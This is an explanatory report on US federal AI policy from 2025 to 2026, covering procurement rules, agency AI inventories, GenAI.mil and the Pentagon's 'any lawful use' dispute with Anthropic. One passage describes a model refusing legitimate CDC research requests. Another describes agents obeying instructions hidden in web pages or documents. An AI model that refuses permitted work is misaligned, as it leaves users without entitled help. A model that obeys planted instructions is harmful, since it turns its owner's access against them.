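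The plan has eleven recommendations on adoption by civilian agencies and the Pentagon, but only one in its section on protecting American AI from security threats. Under that recommendation, defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies and CAISI were to help developers guard against hackers, insiders and other threats. The White House did not propose a minimum security standard for model weights or revive the export license that Commerce had dropped in May. Elsewhere in the plan, it proposed technical standards for high-security military and intelligence data centers, which would have to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". RAND's level 5 is meant to stop roughly the same attackers, and RAND had judged that level not yet achievable.

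The White House also encouraged American companies to publish open weights, partly because open models might become global standards in business and research, but it left the decision to each developer. Officials were offering to help companies protect some weights while encouraging them to publish others. These aims are compatible if the published models are less capable than the protected ones, but the plan did not require that.

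The plan argued that because America leads in AI, its models show what adversaries will soon have. If CAISI and the developers find that an American model can help make a chemical weapon, the government has some warning of what foreign models may do later. This is a good reason to test early and repeatedly. But the plan recommended only testing "in partnership with" developers, and did not specify what officials should do if a model proved dangerous.

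The White House acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and that this unpredictability makes AI hard to use in defense "where lives are at stake". It proposed a research program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to make models more understandable and easier to control, but it pushed for adoption without waiting for the results.

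### The order against "woke AI"

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles:

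- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be nonpartisan and not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas". Developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Trump gave examples of the behavior he had in mind. One image generator had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races.

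New contracts had to require compliance with the principles. If an agency ended a contract because a supplier broke the terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the supplier would pay for removing the model. The order also required OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, was due by November 20 but came out on December 11. The guidance relies mainly on disclosure. An agency seeking a language model must ask the supplier for its acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

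An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training, content filters and the hidden instructions that tell a model how to respond. It can request the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of prompts on political topics. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where possible.

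The contract should identify these requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which makes it easier to end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. This wording may also increase the legal risk for a supplier that gives false answers, because material falsehoods in claims for federal money can lead to fraud suits. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures. Where practicable, they should also amend existing contracts before using an option to extend them. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB renews it. It exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them too.

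According to Government Executive (2025), some experts worried that rejecting models for outputs the administration disliked could harm free speech. The government can reasonably reply that it is a customer, and any customer may turn down a product that gives inaccurate or slanted answers. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and suppliers can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the judgments built into their models.

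The order partly settles what counts as neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology and says this includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars disagree about how much such concepts explain, so a model that discusses them as possible explanations might be accurate and still look suspect to an official applying the order. The order names no right-wing ideology. M-26-04 doesn't set a score that models must reach on a bias test, so each agency has to judge whether a model is neutral.

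The effects could also reach people outside government, because a developer might find it cheaper to adjust the model it sells to everyone than to train a separate one for federal buyers. A company can limit this by adding government-specific instructions or filters to a shared model, and M-26-04 lists such controls among the things agencies may ask about. So the direct burden on suppliers is fairly light, and the objection mostly concerns how a future official might use the discretion the order creates.

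### The Pentagon's four agreements

Purchasing moved faster than the rules. On July 14, 2025, nine days before the plan and the order, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, so the Pentagon could spend up to $800 million in total, but it was not committed to spending anything close to that.

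The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows" (in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence) for a range of missions. CDAO (2025) described this as a "commercial-first" approach that would use products companies had already built. The office was also offering models to military commands and headquarters staff through an Army service, and to others through existing Pentagon data platforms such as Maven Smart System. Kelly (2025), announcing the award on Google's behalf, presented it as continuing a long collaboration with the Pentagon.

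The choice of xAI surprised some observers. Its chatbot Grok had recently made headlines for promoting Nazi ideology, as SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) noted. When the company announced the contract, it also said its products were available to purchase, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). The order on ideological bias came just over a week later, and none of its examples involved Grok.

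Buying from four companies gave the Pentagon some protection against depending on one. M-25-22's detailed rules on lock-in did not apply, because they took effect after the awards and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

### One-dollar deals, USAi and GenAI.mil

GSA used the government's combined buying power to get very low prices for civilian agencies. In August 2025, it announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches for $1, and Google then priced Gemini for Government at 47 cents per agency. In September, xAI agreed to charge 42 cents for 18 months.

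These prices covered almost none of the cost of running the models. The companies presumably expected that federal workers would get used to their products and that agencies would pay more later. M-25-22 was meant to prevent that sort of dependence, and its footnote on pricing warned about discounts that steer spending to one supplier. Still, several companies made similar offers, so an agency could try more than one for next to nothing before committing. Whether the deals prove to be good value will depend on renewal prices and on how much work an agency has by then built around a particular model.

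On August 14, 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform that made it easier for agencies to compare AI models. Agencies could use it for free to try chatbots, coding tools and document summaries with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. USAi implemented much of the procurement toolbox proposed in the Action Plan, which had come out three weeks earlier.

The Pentagon launched its own platform, GenAI.mil, on December 9, 2025, less than five months after reaching agreements with four developers. The platform offered a frontier model to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, almost the department's entire workforce, for unclassified work, including work with controlled unclassified information. The first model was Google's Gemini for Government, and later that month the Pentagon announced that it would add xAI's models.

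### The supplier limits in force

Suppliers' usage policies still applied when agencies signed these deals. CDAO's July announcement did not mention these policies, and none of OMB's three memoranda that year required agencies to have them removed.

Anthropic had the clearest limits. Its contracts banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later said that its contracts with the Pentagon had never included either use.

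OpenAI dropped a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but still prohibited customers from using its products to develop weapons. When it launched its government program in June 2025, it said all uses had to comply with its policies. Google went further in February 2025, when it removed from its AI principles a pledge to avoid weapons and surveillance that violated international norms, but it kept a general policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI. Little is public about the terms xAI negotiated with the Pentagon.

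OMB's memo M-26-04 treated acceptable use policies as ordinary paperwork. OMB wrote that developers usually write these policies to distinguish appropriate from inappropriate uses of their products, and listed them first among the documents agencies must request. An agency could therefore learn what a supplier prohibited before buying a model, but the memo did not cover what to do if the agency objected. The Pentagon addressed this in January 2026 by demanding that suppliers allow any lawful use.

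## What agencies did with AI, 2023 to 2026

When the Pentagon made its demand, civilian agencies had been publishing annual lists of their AI uses for several years. A 2020 executive order first required the lists, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. Each entry, called a "use case", is one application of AI that the agency is planning, testing or running, or has retired.

The lists have grown quickly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 21 agencies listed 710 uses in 2023 and 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 total as 3,611 but counts 56 agencies and growth of 105%. The growth rates differ because GovExec used a 2024 total of 1,757, probably from an early version of that year's list, while Brookings'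 percentages imply about 2,130.

Some of the increase comes from fuller reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research and development projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the government's total rose by about 50%.

The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses of AI, 447, followed by NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) with 367, the Energy Department with 340 and the Justice Department with 314. These five reported over half of the 3,611 uses listed, while 11 small agencies reported 60 between them. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or had not started, and agencies had retired about 9% of all the uses listed. Probably only about a third of the total were in regular operation.

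Many of these uses are unrelated to frontier models and include older kinds of AI, such as systems that recognize objects in images or predict equipment failures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, looked specifically at generative AI in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). GAO identified the likely generative uses at 11 agencies and asked each agency to check the results. The VA did not reply in time, so GAO relied on its own reading of the VA's list.

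GAO found that 32 of 571 AI uses were generative in 2023 (about 6%), compared with 282 of 1,110 in 2024 (about 25%). Of the 2024 uses, 61% supported internal work such as drafting, searching and summarizing, and more than half were still being planned, purchased or developed.

### What the inventories leave out

The biggest gap in public reporting is national security. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report their AI uses, and other agencies can leave out their national security uses. As a result, the public knows much more about how the VA summarizes medical records than about how the military selects targets. Auditors reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Pentagon when choosing purchases to study for GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026).

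AI use in ordinary commercial software is also hard to track. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) called it "impracticable" to report every use of off-the-shelf products separately. Agencies only had to certify that such uses existed, unless a use was high-impact. Suppliers also sometimes add AI that an agency didn't ask for. GAO found that a supplier had added a chatbot to software GSA had bought to track building maintenance.

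The lists also don't include AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort that began in 2025. Most basic research is exempt.

Agencies also apply the reporting rules differently. Some listed statistical programming languages, such as R, as AI, while others did not. In an earlier audit of 23 large civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 of them correct or complete their inventories. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk. It released its first in March 2026, listing seven uses.

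Because of these gaps, the totals are a poor measure of how much agencies rely on AI. An entry might describe a tool that five analysts tried once or one that thousands of people use every day.

### How many people use the new platforms

Officials have released few usage figures for civilian agencies. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. This figure measures access, and many of those employees may seldom use the chatbot.

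The Pentagon has been much more eager to publicize GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. The platform had more than 1.2 million users by late April (DefenseScoop, 2026) and 1.5 million in June, up from about 80,000 people using AI in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Department of War said more than 1.6 million people had tried it by the end of June. The department also credited the platform with cutting many tasks "from months to days", but usage figures cannot confirm that.

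*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, according to James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering. Mazol also said that about half a million seemed to use generative AI almost every day. That is about a sixth of the workforce, which is a lot for a platform less than a year old.

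A day after that report, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. Graham's figure covers a single week and Mazol's covers all users to date, so they cannot both be right if they count users the same way. Mazol's number may have been out of date, or the officials may have defined users differently.

### High-impact uses and the April 2026 deadline

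Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, about 12% of the total. The VA had 215 of them, including tools that summarize clinical data. In 2024, under the older categories, agencies marked 351 uses, or 16.5%, as affecting rights or safety.

Much of the argument about these figures concerns the phrase "principal basis". Agencies decided that 110 uses on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses were not high-impact, in many cases because AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. About 85% of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 kept a high-impact label, but 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement tools, including machine learning used to sort threats reported to FBI field offices.

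Even two parts of the Department of Homeland Security read the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed uses from the high-impact category if AI output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label while noting that AI was not the sole basis for its decisions. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That would cover a larger number of trivial uses, but officials would have less room to argue that a system falls outside the rules.

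There is no reliable count of how many high-impact uses met OMB's April 3, 2026, deadline for the minimum practices. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. An agency may have tested a system properly but failed to fill in the form, so this figure does not show how many uses were unsafe. Some agencies also updated their inventories around the deadline.

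The authors of FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* contacted 28 agencies, and the results were mixed:

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired or pulled back four others |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact use and said it complied; said it had paused or ended any use that did not |
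| NASA | Said its one use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as unfinished and had no completed independent review |
| State | Met some requirements for two uses but gave no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet comply |
| Energy | Relabeled two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
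| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory |

Energy's decision looks defensible, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. Homeland Security's missing update matters much more, because the department's agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identities against biometric records. The department classes the app as high-impact. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but the department had known about the deadline for a year.

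FedScoop found very few waivers. The clearest example was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. Government-wide totals for waivers, and for extensions under the 2024 rules, are hard to find. But the known cases suggest that agencies could avoid the minimum practices more easily by relabeling a use than by asking for an exception.

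### Do safeguards slow adoption?

Trump officials have blamed bureaucracy for slow adoption, while Biden officials argued that clear rules would speed it up. The best evidence for the first view comes from the officials whom GAO consulted at 12 agencies, including the Pentagon, about their difficulties with generative AI:

| Difficulty | Agencies reporting it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Existing federal policy | 10 |
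| Getting enough computing power and other technical resources | 8 |
| Funding | 7 |
| Hiring and training staff | 6 |
| Keeping their own use policies up to date | 6 |
| Biased or false outputs | 5 |
| Data security rules that may prevent some research | 5 |
| Delays in FedRAMP approval | 3 |

Policy ranks first in the table, but the category is very broad. The audit's examples are mainly privacy, cybersecurity and purchasing rules, many of which apply to all software. VA officials said privacy policy could stop them from sharing information with other agencies. The table shows only how many agencies mentioned a problem, so a rule that annoys ten agencies could delay work less than a staff shortage that stops work at six.

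The minimum practices are unlikely to be the main obstacle. They apply only to high-impact AI, so the other 88% of reported uses don't require most of the work. Reported uses also roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024, when Biden's stricter rules were coming in, and grew by only 69% the following year. If the rules were slowing agencies down, one would expect the opposite pattern, though changes in reporting make this weak evidence.

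The rules can still discourage officials from using AI. A separate GAO review, *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), identified 94 AI-related requirements in federal laws, orders and guidance, and an official who is unsure which ones apply may decide not to start. A Brookings assessment that drew on interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies found some support for this. People who had successfully expanded pilot projects stressed how important it was to have a supervisor's explicit permission to experiment. White House directives under both presidents had also given them cover. That fits the Biden administration's argument fairly well, although officials may want clear permission without detailed safeguards.

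**Skilled staff.** The government has posted more than 56,000 technical job listings since 2016, but only about 1,600 explicitly mention AI. The number mentioning AI reached 318 in 2024, but only 160 full-time listings did so between the start of 2025 and April 2026, when Brookings published its findings. Some of the people hired under Biden were probably easy to dismiss in the 2025 workforce cuts because they were still on probation, though nobody knows how many left. Hiring is slow, especially for jobs that need a security clearance.

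The shortage affects purchasing as well as technical work. For its 2026 review, GAO examined 13 AI purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, GSA and the VA. It chose the purchases for variety, so they do not represent all federal buying. Officials at all four agencies and the Commerce Department said they lacked access to experts. Staff on a VA project to speed up benefits claims struggled to write good criteria for choosing a supplier because they did not have enough technical knowledge.

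**Procurement and budgets.** VA leaders told the auditors that contracts under the main purchasing regulations can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval, and that by then an agency is no longer buying innovation. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned from AI purchases, so one office could easily repeat another's mistake, but all four agreed to start keeping such records. Agencies begin planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so it is hard to set aside money for models that do not exist yet.

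**Old systems and old procedures.** Brookings mentions outdated infrastructure and poor data management as established barriers to new technology, but does not estimate how much they delay AI. It gives more detail on procedures designed for software that seldom changes. An authorization to operate depends on a security check at one point in time, and major changes usually require another. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to survey the public about a new tool may wait six to nine months for approval.

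Security approval is also a safeguard, and it can cause long delays. OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT was joining GenAI.mil (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). It went live on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). xAI's Grok also went live in August, eight months after the Pentagon announced it. People still adopted AI during these delays because Google's Gemini was already available, and GenAI.mil gained well over a million users in that time.

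The evidence that safeguards slow adoption is much stronger for security checks and general purchasing rules than for the minimum practices on high-impact AI. Neither Brookings nor GAO measured how many months each obstacle adds, so any ranking of the obstacles is partly guesswork. Shortages of expertise and slow contracting probably delay adoption more than the AI-specific rules do, because they affect nearly every project.

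### Safeguards that got in the way, and safeguards that were missing

In 2025, the general commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These refusals came from the supplier's own limits rather than OMB's rules. CDC staff study dangerous diseases, so they presumably have good reasons to ask questions that a company would not want its model to answer for everyone.

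Anthropic started the repair promptly but did not finish it immediately. It described the issue as "almost resolved" in emails to the Pentagon that began in December 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw no sign in the record that the CDC suspected malice or negligence or was unhappy with the outcome.

The case shows that a supplier's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, and that the supplier can adapt them for a customer with unusual needs without loosening them for the public. The Pentagon's lawyers later emphasized the episode in their dispute with Anthropic.

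Missing safeguards can also stop work. The closest American example in the inventories is the VA's withdrawal of four systems. Around the April deadline, the department retired some and moved others back to the pre-deployment stage, so the minimum practices no longer applied to them. The timing suggests they could not meet the requirements, though the VA may have had other reasons.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses AI to assess damage after disasters, but it did not obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not share the model's outputs with other federal agencies or with states, which often need to know what areas are badly hit. For a separate FEMA tool that helps communities plan for disasters, staff used an existing contract to save time and then could not require the supplier to keep testing the tool after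 the award.

Neither FEMA case involved documented injury to the public. The best-known harms occurred in the Netherlands and Australia, where failures of automated government systems caused serious financial and psychological hardship. The scandal in the Netherlands helped bring down the Dutch government. Those systems were far simpler than a frontier model, but they made decisions about people's benefits, a use that OMB's high-impact category covers.

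### What AI agents add

When an AI agent fills in forms or sends messages by itself, its mistakes may take effect before anyone reads them. As the district court noted, models can stray from what their makers intended, and the risk is greater when they act with little or no human supervision.

Agents also create new openings for attackers. Someone can hide instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it may follow them, using the access its owner gave it. Giving the agent less access limits the damage but also makes it less useful. Pentagon and Energy Department officials told GAO for its 2025 review that generative AI was exposed to cybersecurity threats and that the government needed to do more to fix the weaknesses.

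Pentagon staff have adopted agents quickly. They had built 100,000 on GenAI.mil by April 2026, according to Harper, and the Department of War spoke of "hundreds of thousands" by the end of June. Many are probably simple assistants that their creators tried once or twice. But even if only a few thousand do real work, checking them one at a time would be a large job for a department that already reports a shortage of AI experts.

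The "principal basis" test also becomes harder to apply. Suppose an agent collects the records on a benefits claim, decides which ones matter and drafts a refusal for an official to sign. The official formally makes the decision, but the agent may have largely determined it by choosing what the official saw. The official's signature does not by itself take the use out of the high-impact category, but the agency would have to notice how much the agent had influenced the result.

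Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents and maps the work they do. His main public worry was a shortage of computing power. Companies are putting AI into everything, he said, and "we don't have the capacity". Agents increase demand because a single task can require many calls to a model. Stanley wanted the department to match the size of the model to the job, which would often mean using one smaller and cheaper than a frontier model.

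At the same conference, Mazol said the Pentagon would extend frontier models to its Secret and Top Secret networks and to its most restricted programs. OMB's minimum practices don't apply to any of these, and the public inventories don't list them.

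## January to March 2026: the Pentagon demands "any lawful use"

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

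The fullest account of what followed is the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which drew on the government's file and sworn statements from both sides.

### From the first emails to the ultimatum

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. Amodei argued that Claude's training and testing had not made it safe for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. He said it was not yet reliable in such warfare, where mistakes could be grave, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In an email of January 15, he wrote that Anthropic set the limits because it knew its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that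 it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude if it wanted a different supplier.

Michael later said that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's usage limits. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations apart from its usage policy.

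Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9. In his memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), he told officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by July 8). He wrote that the department must use models free from "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

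Most of the memorandum was about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He ordered seven "pace-setting projects", including one to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that the models were still too unreliable, so the two sides disagreed about the risks as well as about who had the right to decide.

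The memorandum also makes "lawful" a less stable standard than it sounds, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, which a secretary can rewrite. A contract that allows any lawful use can therefore become more permissive when the department relaxes one of its own rules, without the supplier's agreement.

Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and in February he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject. News stories quoted Hegseth saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

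By then the Pentagon depended on Claude for some of its most sensitive work. Until late February, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The military had used it in the raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, through the software company Palantir. Defense officials admitted that replacing it would be very difficult.

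Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, who attended, later described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He mentioned no security flaw in Claude.

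He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses, and made two threats. The Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to security. A product can be both, as fuel from an unfriendly neighbor can be, but the two measures do conflict. If Hegseth really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models, it would have been strange to force the company to supply more of them.

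### What the two limits covered

The limits Anthropic kept were fairly narrow. Amodei supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and for partly autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected to using current models for them, and had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance of Americans on principle, regardless of how good the models became.

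Neither limit was new, and Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, they had not held up the military's adoption of Claude.

Anthropic also had very little power to enforce its restrictions. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model, so it might never have learned of a violation. If it had learned of one, it could have complained, gone to court or refused to supply the next version. Refusing was probably its only real leverage, and it mattered because Hegseth wanted each new model almost as soon as it came out.

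This makes the dispute look out of proportion to the limits. The Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic remove terms that had apparently not hindered it, and Anthropic was risking its government business for terms it could not police. Both were probably thinking about precedent. A contract with one supplier would show other suppliers what terms they could ask for, and the models would soon be able to do much more.

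### February 27 to March 6

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. If Anthropic did not help during that time, he wrote, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences.

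A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as a boot supplier's advertising.

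Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. Over the next few days, the Treasury, the VA and others cut off access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS".

Michael wrote the formal justification afterward, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also cited the company's insistence on limits beyond those in the law, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its questioning of how the military had used Claude. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think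 we are very close here."

The letter that Anthropic received later on March 4 was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred the company from supplying products for national security systems, either directly or as a subcontractor. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published on March 5, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation could not restrict work unrelated to their Pentagon contracts. He promised to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition, and apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post in which he had attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI. The same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks.

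Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts but didn't ask either to make the Pentagon buy Claude. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) conceded that the department "may choose its contractors, negotiate its contract terms" and manage them under ordinary purchasing law.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier can add its own rules, the limits on American military power will depend on which company won a contract and what its executives believe at the time. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if another supplier refused to let the military use its model to defend a particular ally.

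Amodei accepted that the military, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. But that principle does not settle the dispute, because a usage policy binds the government only if the government, or a contractor working for it, agrees to the terms, and agreeing to a limit in a contract is itself a use of public authority. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov under these limits since March 2025. The argument from this principle is also weaker on questions that Congress has not considered, because "lawful" then means whatever executive branch lawyers conclude that older statutes allow.

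The objection to a veto is also practical, because it is unclear exactly what "mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" cover. If software on a ship identifies incoming drones and fires before a sailor could react, the captain needs to know in advance whether the contract forbids this, since there would be no time to call the supplier during an attack. If Michael's account of the December 4 meeting is accurate, Anthropic's system of exceptions could have worked very badly. But clearer drafting might have fixed that, and the two sides were still exchanging drafts in March. The Pentagon could also have kept Claude for planning and intelligence analysis and bought something else for weapons.

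Michael also argued in the memorandum that a supplier could create doubt in the middle of an operation even without a hidden off switch. It could withdraw its engineers, delay the next version or make contractors nervous about how they use the current one. A commander who worries about this may stop relying on a tool that works well. This is a reasonable concern about any important supplier, and it is stronger for a company that has publicly said there are things it won't help with.

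Michael had little evidence that Anthropic would behave this way. His example was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop it, and before the ban Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The ban was probably more disruptive than the remark, because it required the military to replace a model it relied on during what Amodei called "major combat operations".

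### Anthropic's case

On weapons, Anthropic argues that a model's maker knows how the model fails. Somebody in an office may notice a model's error, but a fully autonomous weapon acts on it and may kill civilians or American troops.

The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision, and it knows much more than Anthropic does about battlefields. Amodei's public statement gave no error rates or test results. But Hegseth's memorandum listed "test and evaluation" among the areas where officials should eliminate "blockers", and this pressure to hurry makes it harder to trust the Pentagon to catch a model's mistakes.

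Anthropic's argument also applies only to current models, since Amodei made a claim about "today's technology". Models may eventually be good enough, and somebody will have to decide when they are. Leaving that decision partly to the maker is awkward, because the maker knows the model best but would also earn money by judging it ready.

The surveillance argument is stronger. As Amodei pointed out, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record usually reveals little, and when people had to sort and connect the records themselves, officials could do this for only a limited number of people. AI could do it automatically for almost everyone. That would remove a practical protection people had taken for granted, without any change in the law.

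OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, the Pentagon would have given up very little by accepting Anthropic's limit.

The remedy is the weak point, because an outdated law is a good reason for Congress to change it but a less obvious reason for a company to fill the gap. Anthropic's ban would have covered only its own models, so the Pentagon could have analyzed the same records with another company's. Anthropic also could not see the prompts, so Americans would still have had to trust the Pentagon to obey the ban.

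### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on February 27, the day of the ban, and published part of the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company claimed its deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

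The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This is weaker than Anthropic's limit, because it prohibits only what another rule already prohibits. OpenAI said that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but not for the more general phrase "Department policy".

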